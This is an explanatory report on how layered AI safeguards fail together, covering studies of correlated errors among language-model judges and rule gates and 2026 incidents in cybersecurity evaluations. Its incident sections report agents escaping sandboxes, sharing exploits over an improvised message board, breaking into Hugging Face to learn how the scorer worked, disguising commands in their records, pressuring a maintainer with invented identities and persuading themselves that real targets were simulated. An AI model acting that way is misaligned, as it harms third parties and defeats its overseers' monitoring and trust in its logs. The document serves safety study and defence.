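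In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and never tested for independence. Independence concerns how often programs fail on the same input, and in their own experiment apparently unrelated faults had often made programs do so. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA-led replication that one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on. It used 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures weren't independent.

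The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, but Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had run a controlled experiment that could show it.

Extra versions can still help despite their shared failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the 1986 data that three programs with majority voting fail about 19 times less often than one. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640 times. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated.

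Littlewood and colleagues were responding to Hatton's argument that several ordinary versions are a better investment than one excellent version, and increasingly so as the required reliability rises. When the programs were more reliable, voting tended to help more in the 1986 data but less in the NASA data. An operator therefore can't work out the benefit of an extra version from the reliability of the existing ones.

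### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

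The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Most of the joint failures occurred because many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages hardly helped. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

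| Programmers | Average failures per million inputs, one program | Three programs voting | Three programs voting, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (1986) | 698 | 37 | About 1 |
| Coding agents (2026) | 387 | 131 | About 0.3 |

Voting helped the agents' programs less than the students', although it protected against the worst programs. The least reliable program failed 10,469 times, while no trio failed more than 419 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. Having agents write three versions costs little, so a threefold reduction may well be worthwhile. But multiplying the failure rates would have predicted a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

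### Language models that make the same mistakes

These programs came from different models and still failed alike. Goel and colleagues developed a general measure of how often two language models agree on wrong answers, after allowing for chance. According to Ghanem, they found that models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. This may be because better models stop making easy mistakes and fail mainly on questions that are hard for all of them. Goel and colleagues also found that models which share more errors are worse at overseeing each other.

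Using models from different companies doesn't prevent layers from failing together. *Correlated errors in large language models* (2025), which Yang cites, found that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer in most cases. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

Ghanem proposes a test of whether a model that checks another model's work makes related errors. The tester divides the checker's miss rate on flaws the other model introduced by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models' errors are unrelated. A checker that misses 30% of the other model's flaws but 10% of planted flaws has a ratio of 3. Ghanem's broader claim, that models fail together across writing, defending and testing software, remains a hypothesis.

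An operator might prefer to predict shared errors before building a stack. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this for 38 models, using only their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well two models' answers compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined, the distance between them is:

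(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 1,900 bytes, the answers share little structure and the distance is 0.9. If it compresses to 1,400 bytes, the distance is 0.4. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of each answer and repeated the calculation to remove the part of the result that came only from length or common characters. They take what remains as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers.

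They compared this measure with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer errors on all ten, but the association was weak, with an average correlation of −0.216 after controlling for the models' abilities and for similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for their distance gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability. Differences in what the answers meant had no such effect once the distance measure was held constant, so two judges that explain their verdicts differently may still make the same errors. Tieman and Markou tested only questions with fixed answers and left tool-using agents to later work.

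### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang's study of October 2026 measured joint failures among action gates directly. It used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, each with a label. A gate should block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for the other 180. Five layers judged every action:

- A rule layer compared the text of the action with 174 patterns.
- Four language models acted as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus series.

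Each layer could allow an action, warn, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges, because many of the dangerous actions had descriptions that revealed the danger. Another judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, missed several dangerous actions in one collection without the descriptions, but none when it could read them.

To express how much protection a stack gives, Yang defines its number of multiplication-equivalent layers. Let P be the joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Then:

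multiplication-equivalent layers = ln P / ln g

This is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would have the same joint miss rate as the actual layers. It is 2 if two layers' miss rates multiply, and 1 if two equally accurate layers always fail together. In the earlier example, where a tenth of harmful actions were hard for every layer, four layers had a joint miss rate of 6.9%, making them equivalent to only 1.16 independent layers.

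Two pairs from Yang's data show the difference between adding a judge and adding rules:

| | Two judges | Rules and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual miss rates | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Geometric mean of the miss rates | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Calculation | ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 | ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 |
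| Multiplication-equivalent layers | About 1.3 | About 2.1 |

Adding a second judge halves the first judge's misses. Adding the rules cuts them to an eighth, although the rules are less accurate than the second judge.

The lowest possible value rises above 1 when the layers differ in accuracy, because a stack can't miss more than its best layer does. For the rules and the judge in the table, the minimum is 1.06. For a judge and a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, it is at least 1.83, so a reading of 1.9 for that pair gives almost no information about whether they fail independently.

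### Why four judges were worth less than two layers

Whether the stack stops an action that it sends for review depends on the reviewer, so Yang calculated every result twice.

| Stack | If a review counts as a catch | If a review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and any one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
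| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. When a review counts as a miss, all four missed the same 19 dangerous actions, and the rule layer caught 17 of those. The values for all five layers combined are very uncertain because they are based on only the two actions that all five missed.

The correlations between layers follow the same pattern. Yang used a coefficient that is 0 when two layers' misses are unrelated and 1 when they miss exactly the same actions. When reviews were counted as misses, the median was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.014 for pairs of the rule layer and a judge. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the four pairs that included the rule layer.

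Pairing judges from different vendors made little difference. Pairs that combined the DeepSeek judge with one of the other four were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. Adding a second judge from another company will therefore probably not make the errors independent.

Yang also repeated the measurement with fixed versions of the Claude models. Individual miss rates changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless ones. The value of the pairs changed little, at 1.20 to 1.37 for two judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for the rules with a judge. The overlap between layers may therefore be more stable than the accuracy of each layer, which would help operators whose vendors keep updating their models.

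### Accuracy alone was a poor guide

Developers usually report how well a gate performs by itself. To test whether this predicts the gate's value in a stack, Yang counted the dangerous actions that three judges all missed but another layer would catch. The table sums these counts over the four possible sets of three judges, so the same action can count more than once. A review counts as a miss.

| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Additional catches |
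|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and a fourth judge are about equally accurate, but the rule layer adds almost four times as much to the stack. The extra cloud rules made the rule layer a fifth less likely to miss a dangerous action, but added nothing to the stack because the judges already caught the same actions. The rule layer's own score can therefore be misleading, since a developer who looked only at that score would have considered the extra rules a clear success. This was only one set of rules, so it doesn't show that adding rules is generally wasted work.

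A layer that fails differently from the others must also catch enough dangerous actions itself. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems, which they were not written for. If they failed independently of a judge that misses 10.5%, the two would jointly miss about 5.6%, slightly more than the 5.2% for the two judges above. Yang had concluded that a stack of rules and a judge beats a stack of two judges, but withdrew the claim after testing it on this collection. With reviews counted as misses, the stack with rules did better in all 12 comparisons on another collection, but in only one here.

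### What an escalation is worth

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review, while the three Claude judges each referred between 2 and 17. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was easily the most accurate judge. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, only slightly better than the Opus judge's 10.9%.

This choice changed four other conclusions. Counting reviews as catches made GPT-5.5's errors look less correlated with those of the other judges and roughly doubled the apparent benefit of combining vendors. As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 made 21 additional catches instead of 13. The rules' advantage over a second judge also weakened on one collection, where 6 of 12 comparisons were significant instead of all 12. All five changes favoured the judge that deferred most often. Yang calls them all reversals, although some are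 differences of degree.

An operator's true miss rate lies between these two counts, depending on what share of the escalated actions the reviewer stops. GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 2.3% if the reviewer stopped 90% of them, and about 8.7% if the reviewer stopped 13.6%, the rate at which paid testers refused dangerous commands. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show which is more realistic.

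### Why the study didn't establish independence

Showing that the rules and the judges fail independently takes more than finding no significant correlation between them. Before collecting the final set of verdicts, Yang specified how close to independence the results had to be. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules miss it, divided by the odds when the rules don't. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang required the data to rule out ratios below 0.5 or above 2.

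None of the four pairs passed. For the rules with GPT-5.5, the ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.31 to 10, because the two layers missed only two actions in common. All four pairs passed a second, looser test, but so did two judges whose errors were clearly correlated, so Yang discarded that test. Stronger layers make the ratio harder to estimate because they leave fewer joint misses to analyse.

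The pattern was also weaker on another team's data. All 1,119 original actions came from the project that built the rule layer, so Yang also tested the layers on a collection of risky commands from another team. Every layer missed most of these. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so adding the rules to a judge still helped more than adding a second judge, but by less than before.

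Yang also could not determine why the judges fail together. They might share a flaw, or some actions might be difficult for every judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method of calculation.

The study's main limitation is that people and language models wrote the actions in advance, and nobody revised an action after seeing it blocked. A value near 2 is therefore an average over these collections and does not measure protection against an attacker or optimisation loop that adapts to the layers.

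### Safeguards under an adaptive attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) measured joint failures with an adversary that does adapt. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards meant to stop harmful answers around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, and had an automated attacker try to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a separate guard model that checks requests and answers, two text filters, and two detectors that read the chat model's internal activity.

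The study separates three measures that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | If the attacker targets each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests get past both? | Correlations of 0.488 to 0.646 for the 15 pairs without the guard model |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Do two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt? | Correlations of 0.016 to 1.000 |
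| Assembled-stack residual | How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed? | 57% for six safeguards, 2.3% with the guard model added |

The behaviour-level correlations arise mostly because some requests are easier for the attacker than others. Since the attack involves chance, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran it repeatedly against the chat model without safeguards. The successes in two such runs had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the margin of error. Adjusting for the difficulty of the requests reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171.

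The prompt-level figures need a similar check. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed along the chat model's own answers. The figure is therefore not evidence that the safeguards share a weakness. The only safeguard without a neural network, a statistical test of the text, blocked seven prompts. It is the closest equivalent to Yang's rule layer and works least like the others, but a layer that blocks so few prompts can't add much to a stack.

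The assembled stack stopped fewer attacks than tests of the individual safeguards predicted. The attack succeeded 65% to 75% of the time against each of the six safeguards other than the guard model. Multiplying those rates, which assumes the safeguards fail independently, predicts a 14% success rate against the stack. Counting the requests that got past every safeguard in separate tests allows for correlation and predicts 47%. The measured rate was 57%, so by Yang's formula the six safeguards were worth about 1.7 layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

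The full stack also refused 83 out of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Tests of each safeguard alone had suggested that it would refuse 60. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the instructions to the chat model, so the others receive different input than they did in their own tests. Action gates that only read a proposed action and return a verdict should interfere with each other less.

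Nearly all the protection came from the guard model, which alone reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Once it was in place, the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different kind of attacker with about a thirtieth of the search budget, and 19% of its attacks got past the guard model. A layer's strength and its overlap with other layers therefore depend on the attacker, so an operator can't look up a fixed value for either. On a second chat model with stronger safety training, the attack succeeded so rarely that the baseline correlation varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between runs, which is too wide a range to compare safeguards usefully.

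## Agent incidents of 2026 and the layers involved

Experimenters know which layers are in place because they set them up, but operators of real systems may learn only after an incident that they had switched off, forgotten or misconfigured one. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and Google each disclosed or confirmed that agents had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, a developer or government tests a model's capabilities by having it try to break into a practice target. Because the agents were told to attack something, the cases are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show how layers fail outside an experiment.

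### How OpenAI meant to contain its agents

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent research model that it never planned to release on the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI's technical report describes the intended restrictions. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. It could install software only through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network that fetched outside packages for the agents. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone.

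Both kinds of isolation depended on the package server. It could reach the internet although the agents couldn't, and many agents shared it, at first with the same login. Raftari (2026) compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and points out that the server ended up as a source of packages, a target of attack and a shared memory.

Most of the other layers were off during these evaluations. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it left out the classifiers that stop customers from using the models for dangerous hacking. It also left out the usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had omitted its deployment safeguards intentionally. The company's monitors that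 read a model's written reasoning mainly covered internal coding agents and many training runs, and did not cover these evaluations.

That left the network restrictions and staff who responded to general security alerts. In the earlier example of four independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions, switching off two raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 1%, and if a third fails, it rises to 10%. Nobody knows the real rates at OpenAI, but the remaining layers clearly had to catch far more.

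### Warnings from May to July

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the package server and used the server as a message board | An internal team noticed, but the significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, which set off an alert | On-call staff investigated and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
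| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which led to a second alert | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and repaired the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board | Staff had restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems |
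| 19 July | Misused the package server's credentials, which set off a third alert | Staff began to shut the evaluation down |

Staff investigated the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network, but they advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI reports this advice without explaining it. The alert probably looked like normal test activity, since a test of hacking skills always produces activity that resembles hacking. The team in charge of the response was also not the one that had seen similar behaviour in May. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the responders had the causal power to stop the run but lacked the epistemic access to see why they should. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and when, which suggests that the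 old ones were unclear.

Staff responded much more firmly on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a broken server. They removed the shared login, closed the known route and rebuilt the machine, which also wiped the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw in the same server.

Closing one gap works well against a random fault but poorly against agents that are still searching for others. Wiping the board may also have removed less of the agents' progress than it seemed to, because it doesn't undo what a model has learned from the board. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, and it found that the training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

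Agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. OpenAI knew nothing about this at the time. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer.

The alert that ended the evaluation arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff only began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

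### Unsolved tasks and large reasoning budgets

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These are 22% of the total, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Some unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but others are impossible because the flaw the agent has to use doesn't allow a successful attack.

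Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents for much of the reading.

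The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so a flag they already had would have passed. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would make this check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first disclosure had said they were looking for answers. Like the agents in the experiments with impossible tests, they kept looking for a way to pass when they could not pass honestly.

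Participation also varied with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed each agent. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. The agents that mainly drove the incident had reasoning budgets far beyond those in any OpenAI product. Because OpenAI set the budgets, the pattern doesn't only reflect agents writing more after they found others on the board. A lower budget would probably have kept many agents off the board, but it might not have prevented the board itself, which a single agent started and more than 50 others found within a few hours.

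OpenAI quotes one agent that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and left, and describes others that tried to block the transfer of private data. A model's own restraint can work as a layer of defence, but each refusal stopped only the agent that refused, while the rest kept sharing what they found.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records because they expected the scorer to read them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent made one command look like another in a few places. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, which matters because an audit depends on accurate logs.

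### What replaying a safeguard can show

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had left out by running ExploitGym tasks again, this time giving models the system prompt and supporting software that customers get. It reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x". That figure is a possible drop, not an average, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary.

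The other tests were replays, in which a safeguard is run on transcripts of the agents' past actions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

A replay is good evidence that a safeguard can recognise the recorded actions, but it can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked, because nobody was blocking them when they chose those actions. If auto-review had blocked a command, the agent might have given up or tried another route, and it could have warned hundreds of others through the message board.

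Hindsight may also make the result look better than it is. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitor used in its investigation, and it doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the deployed version. It also gives no false-alarm rate, although staff would soon ignore a monitor that paged them about every hacking test.

A page to the security team is only a warning. Staff had two weeks to act after the alert of 27 June, but they let the run continue. Even if the claim is right, an earlier page would have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the evaluation.

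### An open connection at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's network restriction failed under attack, but AISI's test had no such restriction because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

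In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent rather than separate incidents.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused. In another case, a member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it in an isolated environment, which contained it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that the "margin between failure and success was narrow" in several cases.

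The maintainer did what most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do, but had only one proposal from a stranger to judge, while the testers faced a long series of approval prompts.

No agent escaped AISI's sandbox, and AISI's own systems were protected, but nothing protected everyone else. AISI says it had once judged open access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

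Some of the prompts also contained an error that made the agent believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. Those prompts resemble OpenAI's impossible tasks, but the error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where the instructions were correct. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs made contact through an outside service they could all write to.

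AISI detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. OpenAI had received its first alert a day after agents gained control of the package server, but took another three weeks to stop the evaluation.

### Tests that were closed only on paper

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved Claude models breaking into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company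 knew.

The models got out without needing a new flaw and used only basic techniques against their targets. The usual misuse safeguards were off, as they were at OpenAI and AISI. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

Each model responded differently to signs that its target was real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise and carried on.
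- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where 15 real systems installed and ran it. It noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, realised that the company was real and stopped.

Google's case is similar but less well documented. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May 2026 during a test that Irregular ran. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and the model again had internet access by mistake. Google says the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Raftari treats the details as provisional because Google has published no technical report,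 and adds that stopping after gaining access can't replace a check beforehand.

Anthropic's later experiments give another reason not to rely on a model to stop itself. When Anthropic reran the internal model from points in the original transcript, it kept attacking in most of the runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. Making the environment look more real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue.

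Anthropic also replayed the incidents through its safeguards. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the misuse classifiers on a released model would have blocked all three incidents first reported. Auto mode, the action gate in Claude Code, would have blocked two of them. New monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

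The prompt's false statement that there was no internet access weakened several layers. It gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, and the model's reasoning then gave the monitor the same reason. A monitor that reads an agent's explanations can adopt the agent's mistakes, which is why auto mode hides explanations from its gate.

### The incident that the first review missed

The July review relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts worth checking, and this search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems during a test by the same partner.

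Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The second stage covered only 2% of the transcripts, so an incident that left no obvious trace of internet access would have been missed. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and it may share some errors with the Claude models whose work it reviewed.

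### Defeated, absent, misconfigured or ignored

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier to the internet | Defeated | Absent by choice | Misconfigured | Misconfigured |
| Misuse filters | Off by choice | Off by choice | Off by choice | Not public |
| Live monitoring built for the test | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not public |
| Staff response to alerts | First alert did not stop the test | Contained within an hour | No alert to respond to | Not public |
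| How the operator found out | Its own alert, eight days after the break-in began | Its own alert, three days after the activity began | Reviews of old transcripts, months later | Irregular says it told the labs in late July, about two months later |

Only OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, and a simple test of the connection before each run would not have stopped them. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped. AISI's agents had permission to be online, so AISI instead needed limits on what they could do there.

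Staff investigated the alert of 27 June, but the effect was the same as if they had ignored it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a less visible example. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments, including ones where a model could earn a reward by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents.

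Misuse filters were off in every publicly described case, because a test of a model's most harmful capabilities has to remove whatever would stop the model from using them. Filters with a good record among ordinary customers therefore tend to be missing when the hazard is greatest, which is when a model has instructions to attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

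### One vendor, four laboratories

Irregular was the clearest shared dependency. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all compromised real systems during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI cases at Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own environment. A spokesperson for Irregular blamed "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" for all three companies' incidents and declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later confirmed that the Google incident had the same cause.

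This is an industry-scale common-cause failure, in which a single fault at one supplier exposed four competing companies despite their separate models, staff and security teams. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the company corrected the error the same day. A source quoted by Sabin also said that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, so each side could have assumed that the other was checking the boundary.

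The companies also told the public separately. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Irregular had informed them all in late July, but Google's case became public only in September. A reader of the first disclosure would have seen one company's mistake rather than a fault in a shared supplier that might affect others.

OpenAI's package server played the same role on a smaller scale, connecting otherwise separate agents so that a discovery by one became available to all. The agents could keep partial progress between runs, which in the staged search cuts the number of tries from thousands to a few dozen. OpenAI's agents got past its controls one at a time, though it now recommends several independent controls on the grounds that agents would have to get past all of them at once.

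### What finally limited the harm

Outsiders did much of the work of stopping these incidents. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. The software maintainer rejected the malicious code. PyPI's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, although 15 systems had already run it. None of these outsiders had agreed to serve as a safety layer for somebody else's experiment. Such protection is also unreliable, since some victims in Anthropic's tests noticed nothing.

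The operators' own detections came mainly from general security monitoring. Unusual network traffic triggered AISI's alert, and unusual use of credentials triggered OpenAI's final one. Both tools worked without interpreting what an agent was trying to do, so they didn't depend on the agent's explanations.

METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why they ended. If they hit a routine time or token limit, then a resource budget also helped stop the attack, though no one intended it to.

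### Safeguards added afterwards

The operators have since added several of the missing layers. OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment and now requires stronger sandboxes, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

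The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a page about a severe problem and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. A responder could still mistake a real attack for the test working as planned, which may be what happened in June.

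Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also now asks outside testers to confirm that the sandbox is closed and to let the model try to escape under supervision before the real test begins. Testers must also check that each task has a solution, which addresses the impossible tasks that drove much of the activity at OpenAI.

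Prompts must state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as facts about the environment. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a statement that the model has no internet access would be false and may lead the model to believe that nothing it reaches is real. An instruction is still a weak restriction, so it only supplements the closed connection.

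AISI is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. It has published no measurements of how well these changes work.

### Why incident reports give no failure rates

A miss rate is the share of attempted harmful actions that got through. Incident reports include some of the actions that got through, but almost no data on how many were attempted. If one stack let through ten of 20 attempts and another let through ten of 20,000, their miss rates would be 50% and 0.05%, but their incident reports could look identical.

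Anthropic's figure of six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, describes how often several circumstances coincided. It can't be used to estimate how often a working barrier would fail, because most of the runs probably never tested the boundary and the barrier was missing in the six that did harm. AISI's ten runs out of 122 come closer to a rate, because AISI counted every run of one test. However, they measure how often agents went out of scope in particular conditions, some of them faulty, rather than how often a layer failed to stop an attempt.

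Published cases make layers look less effective than they are, because operators seldom record the attempts that a layer stops. A blocked connection leaves one line in a log that nobody has reason to read, while a break-in leads to months of investigation. OpenAI mentions that agents also tried "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities", but gives no count.

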